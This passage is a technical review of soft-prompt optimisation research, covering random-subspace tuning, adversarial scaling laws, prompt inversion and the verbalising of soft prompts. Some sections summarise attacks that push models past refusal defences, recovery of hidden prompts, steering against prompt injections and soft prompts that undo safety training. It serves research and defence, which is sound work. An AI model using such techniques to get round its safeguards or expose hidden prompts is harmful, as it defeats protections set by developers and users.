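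Wu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would train the shift and scale and leave the coordinates at random values. In their nearest experiment, they froze random coordinates and trained the projection matrix, apparently along with the shift and scale, since the parameter counts include them. With about 3,100 trained parameters in each case, this gave 82.9% on MNLI, compared with 83.0% for trained coordinates and a frozen matrix. On the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, the scores were 66.9 and 68.0. At this parameter count, training the coordinates is evidently not essential as long as other parameters are trained.

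Wu and colleagues also try to prove that gradient descent reaches the best possible loss despite the frozen matrix, but they wrongly assume that multiplying a gradient by the projection matrix can shrink it only by a limited factor. A matrix with 2 rows and 768 columns turns every gradient in a 766-dimensional subspace into zero, so the search can stall at a point where a move in the full input space would still reduce the loss. The proof also doesn't use the shift or changes in the scale. If it were valid, training the coordinates alone should have worked, but it did not in the ablation.

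### Gradients of low dimension

The case for random projection assumes that a prompt has only a few directions that matter. Cai and colleagues tested this directly by drawing 5,000 random prompts made of real tokens, computing the gradient of the task loss at each, and estimating the intrinsic dimension of the resulting gradients. Here "intrinsic dimension" has its other sense, as a property of a cloud of points.

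The estimate of the gradients' dimension comes from the distances between each gradient and its nearest neighbours. These distances grow quickly from the nearest neighbour to the twentieth when the dimension is low, but are all about equal when it is high. Across seven tasks, and for prompts of 5 to 100 vectors, the estimate never rose much above 250.

The figure of 250 may be far too low, because this formula greatly underestimates the dimension of a high-dimensional cloud with few points. If 5,000 gradients pointed in random directions in the 5,120 dimensions of a five-vector prompt, the formula would give roughly 230 with 20 neighbours (a calculation that is not in the paper), so the result for short prompts is compatible with no structure at all. For a 50-vector prompt, random directions would give roughly 760, so an estimate that stays near 250 is evidence that the gradients of long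 prompts are concentrated, though their true dimension could still be in the thousands.

### Random subspaces against the full space

Cai and colleagues then compared CMA-ES in the full input space with CMA-ES in a random 500-dimensional subspace. They used five vectors to limit the computation needed for the full search, and gave both searches the same starting prompt and 10,000 queries. The full search reached a lower training loss on all seven tasks.

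Their conclusion that random projections fail to capture the promising regions seems too strong. The subspace did not contain the best prompts that the full search found, but it contained others that were nearly as good on the training examples. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC, the loss was 0.041 in the subspace and 0.025 in the full space, which correspond to typical probabilities of 96% and 98% for the right label. On the hardest task, MNLI, the probabilities were 76% and 78%.

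The second piece of evidence is the distance between the two solutions, which was about 1.4 times the distance from the starting prompt to the full-space solution. Cai and colleagues infer that correcting the subspace solution could take more work than searching the full space from the beginning. But two unrelated moves of equal length in a space this large would also give a ratio of about 1.4, as with the exact-text solutions that Tarasov and colleagues compared. Comparing two full-space runs would show whether the projection affected the distance.

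On test data, the full space had no clear advantage. Cai and colleagues designed a search of the full space that doesn't need the large matrix CMA-ES uses. It also adapts its step size faster than usual, at the rate for a prompt with 500 dimensions. With 50 vectors, this search matched the training loss of black-box tuning on most tasks, but its test scores were slightly lower on five of the seven tasks, tied on one and higher on one. Most differences were within the variation between runs. On MRPC, black-box tuning and four full-space searches all scored 77.33 in every run, which suggests that none changed the model's answers.

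The full-space method outperformed black-box tuning once Cai and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. Its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.4% on SST-2 and from 53.9% to 58.6% on RTE, compared with 88.0% and 54.3% for black-box tuning. They did not add the penalty to black-box tuning, and they reported scores for the best penalty strength on each task, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the projection. The same problem affects their test on the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT, where the full-space method with the penalty did better on six of seven tasks.

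### Curved sets and flat subspaces

The study found that the gradients form a low-dimensional cloud and that a random subspace falls short, and these two findings are compatible. Black-box tuning assumes that only a few hundred fixed directions matter. If there are 250 of them, a random subspace with 500 coordinates can produce any combination of movements along them, so in principle it loses nothing.

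Araya and colleagues proved that, for flat sets, a search needs more coordinates to reach a set with fewer dimensions. This matters if the set of good prompts has a low dimension. A soft prompt of three numbers is like a point in a room. If the good prompts cover a flat wall, a random line is enough to reach them, but if they lie along a curved wire, even a random plane may miss them.

Cai and colleagues measured gradients, which point towards better prompts but do not trace out the set of good ones. A 250-dimensional family of gradients could curve through thousands of dimensions, in which case no flat 500-dimensional subspace would contain it. A round wall gives a simple example. At each point, the direction that matters is perpendicular to the wall, and it changes as you move around. A single angle describes all these directions, but together they span two dimensions.

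By the √(k/D) estimate, 500 coordinates out of 5,120 still keep about 31% of the effect of a small step. The search can make progress nearly everywhere but may miss the final improvements, which fits the slightly higher losses. This explanation is untested, but principal component analysis of the 5,000 gradients would help by showing whether a flat subspace of a few hundred dimensions holds most of their variance.

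### From task accuracy to a chosen completion

A prompt can succeed on a task even if the model would not write the correct label. Sun and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, compared only the scores of the permitted label words. Suppose that after a favourable review the model gives "great" a probability of 2%, "terrible" 1% and "fun" 30%. The answer counts as correct, but under greedy decoding the model would write "fun". The penalty that Cai and colleagues introduced discourages this by favouring prompts that put more of the total probability on the label words.

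The T5 and Llama experiments did have the model generate its answers, but many different outputs could count as correct. Any working that leads to the right number is accepted for a mathematics problem, and any code that passes the tests is accepted for a programming problem, whereas a chosen completion must be reproduced word for word. Reproducing a text also leaves less room for error. A prompt that gets 90% of test questions right is a good one, but a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each token right would complete a 100-token text without error about once in 38,000 attempts.

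Tuning a prompt for task accuracy is harder in one respect than steering a model to a chosen output, because the same prompt has to work on thousands of inputs that the optimiser never saw. Accuracy also depends on what the model can already do, so a failure such as the one on WinoGrande may be due to the model's limits as much as the subspace's.

The amounts of information involved help reconcile the results of the two kinds of experiment. The 36 bits that Tarasov and colleagues obtained from a frozen basis were enough for fewer than nine tokens of new text, but they could specify every label in a training set of 32 examples with two possible labels each.

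## Experiments that count the dimensions needed to change a behaviour

Some researchers measure a model's robustness by how many dimensions of the input an optimiser must control to change the model's behaviour. They count a model as more robust if the optimiser needs more dimensions. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where the behaviour is the label the model gives a picture.

### Images with most of the input fixed

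Godfrey and colleagues tested their rule on networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ImageNet network takes 224 × 224 colour images, so D = 150,528. For each image, they drew a new random subspace and searched it for a small change that would make the network mislabel the image.

Success dropped significantly only when the search controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions, which is still about 15,000 numbers for ImageNet. This threshold depends on the size of the allowed change. By the experimenters' rule, if the limit is on the largest change to any single number, raising it tenfold should lower the threshold to about 1%.

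The success rates also include images that the network got wrong before any alteration. The ImageNet network's accuracy was about 73%, so its curve starts near 27%. Godfrey and colleagues found that, with some standard step sizes, the optimiser never used its full budget. This would have caused some of the failures, so they adjusted the step size.

### Fort's count of forced tokens

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, suspected that attacks work because inputs usually have far more dimensions than outputs, and he varied the number of dimensions in both. He used language models because an experimenter can make their output as long as desired, whereas an image classifier with 1,000 labels outputs only about 10 bits.

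He started with a string of random tokens, added an optimised change to the first few input vectors, and tried to make the model continue with another random string. In the main experiments, the optimiser could change every vector in the context by any amount, so the result was an ordinary soft prompt. For each setting, he estimated the target length t_max at which the success rate fell to 50%. The results followed

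t_max = κfa / n

Here a is the number of vectors the optimiser controls, and f is the fraction of each vector's coordinates that it may change. The same change can also be optimised for n contexts at once, each with its own target. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that changing one whole vector can force.

He also calculated how many input bits the optimiser controls for each output bit it forces:

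χ = dp / (κ log₂ |V|)

where d is the width of the vector and p is the precision, 16 bits. In Pythia-1.4B, one vector has 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits. It forced about 128 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or roughly 2,000 bits, so χ is about 16.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Tokens forced per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
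| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

The ratio stays between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models while the number of weights grows fortyfold, so Fort's description of it as surprisingly constant is fair for that family. The description is less convincing across families. Phi-1 has vectors of the same width as Pythia-1.4B and almost the same vocabulary, but one vector forced only a third as many tokens. Even within the Pythia family, the widest model did worse than the next widest.

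Some of this variation may come from the optimiser, which normally ran for only 300 steps. Tarasov and colleagues tripled the length of book text they could fit into one Pythia-1.4B vector just by raising the learning rate. A better optimiser would similarly lower χ without any change to the model.

The 50% standard is also ambiguous. Fort defines success as reproducing the entire target, but the captions of his curves describe the fraction of target tokens that were correct. If the curves show that fraction, then half the tokens were wrong at t_max, and κ overstates how much text one vector can reliably force.

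### Fort's test on a fraction of the coordinates

For Pythia-1.4B, Fort also let the optimiser change only a fixed, randomly chosen half, quarter or eighth of each vector's coordinates. The results fell on the same line as those for whole vectors, and including them changed the estimate of κ only from 119 to 128. Controlling half the coordinates of two vectors therefore forced about as many tokens as controlling one whole vector.

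This is close to the experiment missing from Tarasov and colleagues' work, because the search stays in a fixed subspace chosen without regard to the target. An eighth of 2,048 dimensions is 256, for which Fort's line gives about 16 tokens. The frozen 256-dimensional basis gives 8.7 tokens in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose vectors also have 2,048 dimensions.

The gap is larger when measured in bits. Sixteen random tokens amount to about 250 bits, or 125 if only half of them were right, compared with a gain of 36 bits from the frozen basis. A random subspace may therefore work better than one learned from 50 unrelated texts. But the models, optimisers and standards of success all differed, and Fort's subspaces consisted of individual coordinates instead of random directions. He did not test fractions below an eighth.

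### Forcing tokens with real tokens

Fort also tried hard prompts, which are made of real tokens, on Pythia-70M. The search went through the prompt one position at a time, tried every token in the vocabulary there, and kept the best. Forcing one chosen output token half the time took about 12 prompt tokens, forcing two took 17 and forcing four took 33. That is roughly eight prompt tokens per output token, whereas a single optimised vector forced 24 output tokens.

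Hard prompts needed about 8 input bits for each output bit, compared with about 22 for optimised vectors. Fort suggests that hard prompts are more efficient because the model was trained on real tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The difference may be larger than he measured, since a search that visits each position only once can easily miss a shorter prompt.

In the same model, placing up to 100 random tokens between the altered vector and the target made no visible difference. With about 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still force about 8 output tokens.

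### Defences tested with a limited share of coordinates

The target can also be a change of behaviour instead of a fixed text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) used the share of controlled coordinates to compare defences against attempts to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

Their own defence, LIRA, changes a model's internal representation of a harmful request to resemble that of a request the model handles safely. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates this training with a phase that trains the model's early layers to get around the defence. The comparison included the models as released and two older defences. One, gradient difference, trains the model away from harmful replies. The other, circuit breakers, pushes the internal representations of harmful requests away from their original directions.

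In these tests, an optimiser altered the input vectors of the harmful request. The tightest limit allowed it to change 1/32 of each vector's coordinates. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 112 of 3,584, and they were the same 112 at every position in the prompt. The total number of adjustable coordinates therefore grows with the length of the request. A request of 32 tokens has 32 × 112 = 3,584 of them, as many as one unrestricted vector.

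Easley and Farquhar limited the coordinates because limiting the distance would not have been useful. Even when the optimiser had no limits, the vectors that produced harmful answers had almost the same length and direction as those of the ordinary request.

They also made the optimiser ignore gradient entries below a small threshold. They call this restriction essential because without it the attacks almost always succeeded against every defence, including their own. The table gives the success rates when the optimiser uses the threshold and controls all coordinates.

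| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 86.9% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 89.8% | 93.9% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 52.3% | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 18.1% | 75.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 9.6% | 49.2% | 28.1% |

Limiting the optimiser to fewer coordinates gave the weaker defences little protection. On Gemma 2 9B, the released model and both older defences failed more often when the optimiser controlled 1/32 of the coordinates than AdLIRA did when the optimiser controlled all of them. The optimiser therefore succeeded against them more than 49% of the time with 112 coordinates per position, and giving it 32 times as many less than doubled its success rate. This is unsurprising, since by the √(k/D) rule a 1/32 share keeps about 18% of the effect of a small step, and the optimiser could move any distance.

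The gradient threshold makes the AdLIRA results harder to interpret. A defence can do well on this test by flattening the loss around ordinary requests, so that the gradient entries fall below the threshold, even if inputs that produce harmful answers are still nearby. Attacks without the threshold almost always succeeded, so such inputs did exist for the defended models. The lower rates in the table show that AdLIRA made them harder for this optimiser to find.

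Prompts made of real tokens were much less successful. With up to ten optimised prompts per request, the success rate on Gemma 2 9B was 57.1% for the released model and 1.5% for AdLIRA. AdLIRA lowered that model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.2 percentage points, but lowered the smaller Gemma model's by 5.9 points.

### Learned and random directions in hidden states

Easley and Farquhar varied the number of coordinates but did not look for the most effective ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues compared learned directions with random ones in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) and found a large difference, but they studied a model's internal states, not its inputs.

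The researchers gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service assistant and then sent it prompt injections, instructions in the input meant to make a model abandon its assigned task. When the model followed an injection, they reran it and changed its hidden state, the vector that passes from one layer to the next, at the final position of the prompt. When they replaced the whole state at layer 24 of 36 with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted, it resisted in 90.5% of cases.

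This hidden state has 2,560 dimensions, but most of the effect came from a few directions. When Wen and colleagues limited the change to the leading principal components of the states, one component reversed 33.3% of outcomes, four reversed 63.1%, eight reversed 81.0% and sixteen reversed 89.3%. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, eight components also achieved about 90% of the full effect, although the hidden states are twice as wide.

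In a slightly different version of the test, eight learned directions changed 85.7% of outcomes and eight random ones changed 38.1%. Eight random directions out of 2,560 would normally keep only about 6% of the length of the intended change, but Wen and colleagues scaled the random change to match the learned one, so the gap reflects the change's direction rather than its size. The 38.1% result also suggests that a large push in almost any direction can sometimes stop the model from complying.

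The directions also depend on the setting they came from. Directions fitted to separate halves of the data had similar effects, but all the data came from one customer service scenario. Even replacing the full state changed only about 12% of outcomes on two more varied collections of prompt injections, compared with 66% and 70% on two others with more repetitive wording.

A soft prompt can change the state at layer 24 only through the earlier layers, and the experiment doesn't test whether any input would produce the required state. The experiment also only made the model resist instructions it would otherwise have followed. However, if input spaces have similarly effective directions, a test with randomly chosen coordinates could make a model look much more robust than it is.

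### Nordby's conditional distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, counts whole vectors instead of coordinates. He proposes measuring how far a behaviour is from the model's default by the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to produce it. A behaviour that needs one vector is easily accessible, one that needs hundreds is remote, and one that no number of vectors can produce may be impossible to reach through inputs.

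Let L(n) be the loss on a task after optimising n vectors. The conditional distance is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T, where T is a chosen standard of performance. Few tasks have an obvious T, so Nordby mostly looks for saturation, the point at which another vector brings no meaningful improvement:

L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

The published formula has the two losses the other way round, which would make the condition true whenever the loss fell.

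He tried six tasks on small models. The table shows the losses for Pythia-160M, except in the row on undoing chat training, which is for a chat version of TinyLlama-1.1B. Losses can only be compared within a row.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Repeat one token | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
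| Predict the token eight places ahead | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
| Find a path across a small board | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Undo chat training | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

Ordinary prediction was a check on the method. The models had already trained extensively on it, so a prompt should not help, and it didn't. Repeating one token took very few vectors. Chess predictions kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.910, but the models still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors adapted scattered abilities, such as formatting moves correctly, rather than uncovering any real skill at chess.

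The loss can also fall while the model still does the task badly. When the task is to predict the token eight places ahead, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8, so even the loss of 8.51 reached with 64 vectors is poor. The prompt may only have made common words more likely.

Undoing chat training was a stand-in for removing a model's safety training. With no soft prompt, the chat model's loss was 0.025 higher than the original pretrained model's. When each model had a soft prompt of 64 vectors, the difference was 0.009. The chat model still switched to dialogue more often than the original, but it had become much more likely to comply with questionable requests.

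Comparing models by number of vectors favours larger ones, because their vectors are wider. One vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. On the one-token repetition task, a single vector lowered the loss to 1.81 in the smaller model and 0.158 in the larger one, but the larger model had twice as many adjustable numbers. Width can't explain every difference, because Pythia-410M did better with one vector than Pythia-70M did with 64 when predicting eight places ahead.

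The main objection to the measure is that a behaviour may seem remote only because the optimiser is weak, and Nordby acknowledges that the result depends on the optimiser. He had limited computing power, could not train most tasks to convergence, and barely explored the training settings. In the pathfinding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16 in both larger models, although the loss was often still falling when training stopped. Pythia-410M with 16 vectors also had a higher loss when repeating a five-token phrase (1.40) than a nine-token one (0.557), which Nordby attributes to unstable training.

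A measured distance is therefore only an upper limit, because a better optimiser might produce the same behaviour with fewer vectors.

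## Attempts to turn an optimised vector into words or move it to another model

When a soft prompt works, there may or may not be text that has the same effect. Some researchers have searched for such text by starting from a model's output or internal state. Others have tried to interpret the vector itself in words.

The term "prompt inversion" covers two problems. One is to recover the original prompt, which is the exact text that somebody gave the model. The other is to find an equivalent prompt, meaning any text that produces a chosen output. If a model writes "Paris", the original prompt may have been "The capital of France is", but "The Eiffel Tower stands in" works equally well as an equivalent prompt. A chosen output may have many equivalent prompts or none, so only the recovery problem always has exactly one right answer.

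### Recovering a prompt from the output

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes SODA, a recovery method that searches a continuous space but ends with real tokens. At each prompt position, SODA keeps one adjustable number for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. A position might start with equal weights on all tokens and later have 0.7 on "cat", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.1 on "tree".

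Gradient descent adjusts the token weights to bring the model's output closer to the observed one. After each step, SODA runs the model on the real prompt made of the highest-weighted token at each position and stops if the output matches.

In TinyStories-33M, the small story-writing model used in most of the tests, each input vector has 768 numbers, but SODA adjusts 50,257 weights to set it, one for each token the model knows. The extra weights did not help by themselves. A basic search over weights recovered 23.4% of prompts, and one over embeddings recovered 24.6%. The rate reached 79.5% only after Skapars and colleagues changed the optimiser, mainly by pulling the weights back towards zero at every step and resetting the search periodically.

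The 79.5% comes from a test on 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens, in which the search could use the model's scores for every possible next token. The best earlier method recovered 19.7%. SODA recovered nearly all prompts of up to five tokens, but only 66.0% of those with eight and 13.6% of those with ten. Ordinary language was easier, and SODA recovered 95.7% of extracts from children's stories. Qwen-2.5-3B was much harder to invert than TinyStories-33M. SODA recovered 42.4% of its five-token prompts and 2.9% of its seven-token prompts.

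When SODA had only 25 tokens of output text and no scores, its recovery rate on the random prompts for TinyStories-33M fell from 79.5% to 3.6%. A separate test on prompts of one to three tokens shows how much the scores matter:

| Scores available at each output position | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
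| Top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

A hundred tokens of text were less useful than the ten highest scores for a single token. Three random tokens contain about 47 bits, and a continuation may reveal few of them, because once a story is under way each new word depends mostly on the words before it. The text-only rate had almost stopped rising by 50 tokens. In the bottom row, more output slightly reduced the rate. Extra output cannot remove information, so the limit there was probably the optimiser, which ran for only 1,000 steps.

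### The low-dimensional subspace in the outputs

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents PILS, another method for recovering prompts from scores. PILS relies on a low-dimensional subspace of the model's outputs rather than of its prompt embeddings.

A language model computes a score for each token by multiplying its final hidden state by a fixed matrix with one row per token. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its possible score vectors lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every score, and taking differences between tokens removes it. The log-probabilities of about 4,200 tokens are then enough to reconstruct the hidden state, up to an unknown linear transformation.

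Nazir and colleagues collected these compressed outputs over several steps of generation and trained a second model to translate them into the hidden prompt. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51.1% of held-out instructions exactly, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. It recovered 13.0% of prompts from a different collection of conversations.

The size of this output subspace follows from the shape of the model's last matrix. It doesn't show how many coordinates an optimiser needs at the input, and PILS doesn't optimise a prompt.

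### Unique hidden states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mapping from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states. In principle, the final hidden state is therefore enough to identify the prompt.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as x² − y is zero only along a curve. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous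 distribution therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one.

They then show that gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with zero volume, so training preserves the property. A context window of fixed length allows only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. At 16 bits per number, the 768-number hidden state of GPT-2 Small can take at most 2^12,288 values. There are more possible 787-token prompts than that (the paper does not include this calculation), so some prompts within GPT-2's 1,024-token window must share a state. At 32 bits, there are enough possible values for every prompt that fits in the window to have a different state.

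Collisions seem very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

### Exact recovery from hidden states

Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states at every position, which give it much more information than the last state alone. In these models, the state at each position depends only on the current token and earlier ones. SIPIT can therefore find the first token by trying candidates until one gives the observed first state, then keep that token and do the same at the second position, and so on.

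For a 20-token prompt, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, rather than 50,257^20, the number of possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts in 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone.

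Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study a slower method that keeps the vector continuous for longer. At each position, gradient descent moves a free vector until the model's hidden state matches the target. The method then runs the model on the real tokens nearest to that vector, closest first, and keeps the first one that reproduces the target state.

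On ten-token web extracts, exact recovery in GPT-2 Small rose from 66.9% to 97.5% between two configurations. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to lengthening the candidate list from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. But the better configuration also used twice as many optimisation steps, and in a separate test doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84%, so the extra steps may account for more than half of the gain. The longer list also contains a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the vector only had to narrow the choice to that fifth.

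Even when a single real token is the right answer, a vector that nearly reproduces the target state can have the wrong nearest token. Common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, accounted for the most failures. Słowikowski and Majewski say this is because such tokens are crowded together in the embedding table, so a small error is enough to pick a neighbour. Their counts are weak evidence for this, because common tokens would produce more failures even if every token failed at the same rate. Of 542 failures, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space, but so do most tokens in ordinary English text.

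Wrong choices are easy to detect because the hidden state computed from the chosen token doesn't match the target. By the end of a sequence, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

SIPIT, which checks real tokens throughout its search, recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token. The more accurate configuration of the continuous method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

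### Many prompts for one short output

Injectivity applies to hidden states, but a model discards most of the information in a state when it picks a token, so different prompts can produce the same output. For example, if one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and another gives it 0.87, their hidden states differ, but greedy decoding picks "Paris" for both. Some prompts must share an output, because there are far more ten-token prompts than five-token outputs.

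In principle, the full set of next-token probabilities identifies the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result from hidden states to these probabilities. Consistent with this, Skapars and colleagues' search produced no false matches when it had the scores, even when it assumed the wrong prompt length. With text alone, a prompt that matches perfectly may not be the original.

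### Evil twins

When someone wants a particular output, any prompt that produces it will do. The original prompt may not matter or may never have existed. Bhargava and colleagues found such prompts for many single-token targets. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that reproduce the whole range of replies to a given instruction, and found that these could be unreadable.

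For each of 100 instructions, they collected 100 replies from the open model Vicuna-7B, then searched over real tokens for a prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. To compare a new prompt p with the original p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)]

where the average is over replies to the original. It is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

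For the instruction "Describe the star formation process", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the replies, produced the readable prompt "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. Across the 100 instructions, the search ended closer to the original than GPT-4's prompt was in 92% of cases when it started from that prompt, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

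A twin still differs considerably from its original. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means that the original makes a typical reply about 80 times as probable as the twin does. Evil twins therefore don't contradict injectivity, which rules out only exact matches.

Many twins contain recognisable pieces of the instruction, such as "of stars", but their apparently meaningless tokens also affect the output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown token, the replies changed more for the twins than for the original prompts.

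An appendix describes the same search with soft prompts, using Pythia-1.4B and a single original prompt. As the number of sample replies increased, the soft prompt's divergence from the original approached zero on replies it had not been trained on. An optimised vector can therefore reproduce the general behaviour of a text prompt, not just memorised replies. The demonstration is small because it used one prompt, reported the best of 200 passes through the data, and started from a behaviour that a text prompt was already known to produce.

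### Reading the nearest tokens

The simplest way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the resulting text can be almost anything.

They tuned soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, adding a penalty that kept each prompt close to an unrelated text:

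total loss = task loss + γ × (mean squared distance from the text's embeddings)

Each search started from the embeddings of one of 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The penalty pulls the prompt towards that text, and a larger γ makes the pull stronger.

On SST-2, the film-review task, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest tokens had a 98.1% word overlap with the unrelated text. A prompt that sorts reviews by sentiment could therefore read as an instruction to write a question, or as computer code. On four of the five tasks, overlap was at least 94% and accuracy fell by 2% or less in relative terms. The result was weaker on TREC, a question-sorting task, and for texts of only four tokens, where overlap stayed below 60%.

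Rounding a vector to a token discards nearly all of its information. At 16 bits per number, a GPT-2 Large vector of 1,280 numbers holds 20,480 bits, while identifying one of 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16. A vector could therefore change enough to alter the model's behaviour while its nearest token stays the same.

Khashabi and colleagues set out to create misleading prompts, so their experiment doesn't show that the nearest tokens of an ordinary soft prompt are usually wrong. Lester and colleagues found that individual nearest tokens were often related to the task, although the whole string made little sense. But Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may mislead. With exact-text vectors, Tarasov and colleagues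 reached the same text by moving in nearly perpendicular directions, so there is little reason to expect different solutions to have the same nearest tokens.

### Asking the model to put its soft prompt into words

Hu and colleagues ask the model to state the soft prompt instead of using the nearest-token method. They developed the technique to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to that trait. In their main experiment, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it write 10,000 continuations of number sequences. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on such numbers can give it the same preference.

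The SALVE method first optimises a soft prompt of 128 vectors to make the numbers as probable as possible. The vectors take the place of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, one sentence at a time. It replaces the soft prompt with each candidate text, measures how well the model predicts the numbers, and extends the best candidates.

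The table compares SALVE with LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words, and with GBDA, the token search that fitted the numbers best. Each method had 20 runs, five for each of four animals. The loss measures the fit to unseen number sequences, and the preference is how often the model names the animal as its favourite with the recovered text as its system prompt.

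| System prompt | Loss on the numbers | Preference for the animal | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

The GBDA prompts are gibberish, but they achieve about 63% of the original instruction's reduction in loss, compared with 76% for SALVE. However, they hardly change the animal preference. A prompt can therefore reproduce much of the original instruction's effect on the data used in the search and still fail on other questions.

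SALVE also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs when it sampled complete texts and kept the best one, instead of searching sentence by sentence. Success in this experiment seems to depend on generating many readable candidates and testing each on the data. The test is necessary because the model often produces a generic system prompt or repeats the user's request.

These results don't show that the words describe everything the vectors do. SALVE selects texts by how well they predict the data and doesn't check whether they have the same effect as the soft prompt on other inputs. The texts can also contain invented details. In a related experiment on data selected to encourage flattery, one recovered prompt included a remark about being judgemental about carbs.

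In the main experiment, a short text was also certain to work, because a short instruction had produced the data. When Hu and colleagues instead created the preference by altering the model's internal states, SALVE was much less reliable. In about a third of those runs, its candidates included a text that named the animal, but it selected a different text. Hu and colleagues suggest that a generic text sometimes fits the data better, because a prompt cannot express everything that a change inside the model can.

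### Moving a prompt to another model

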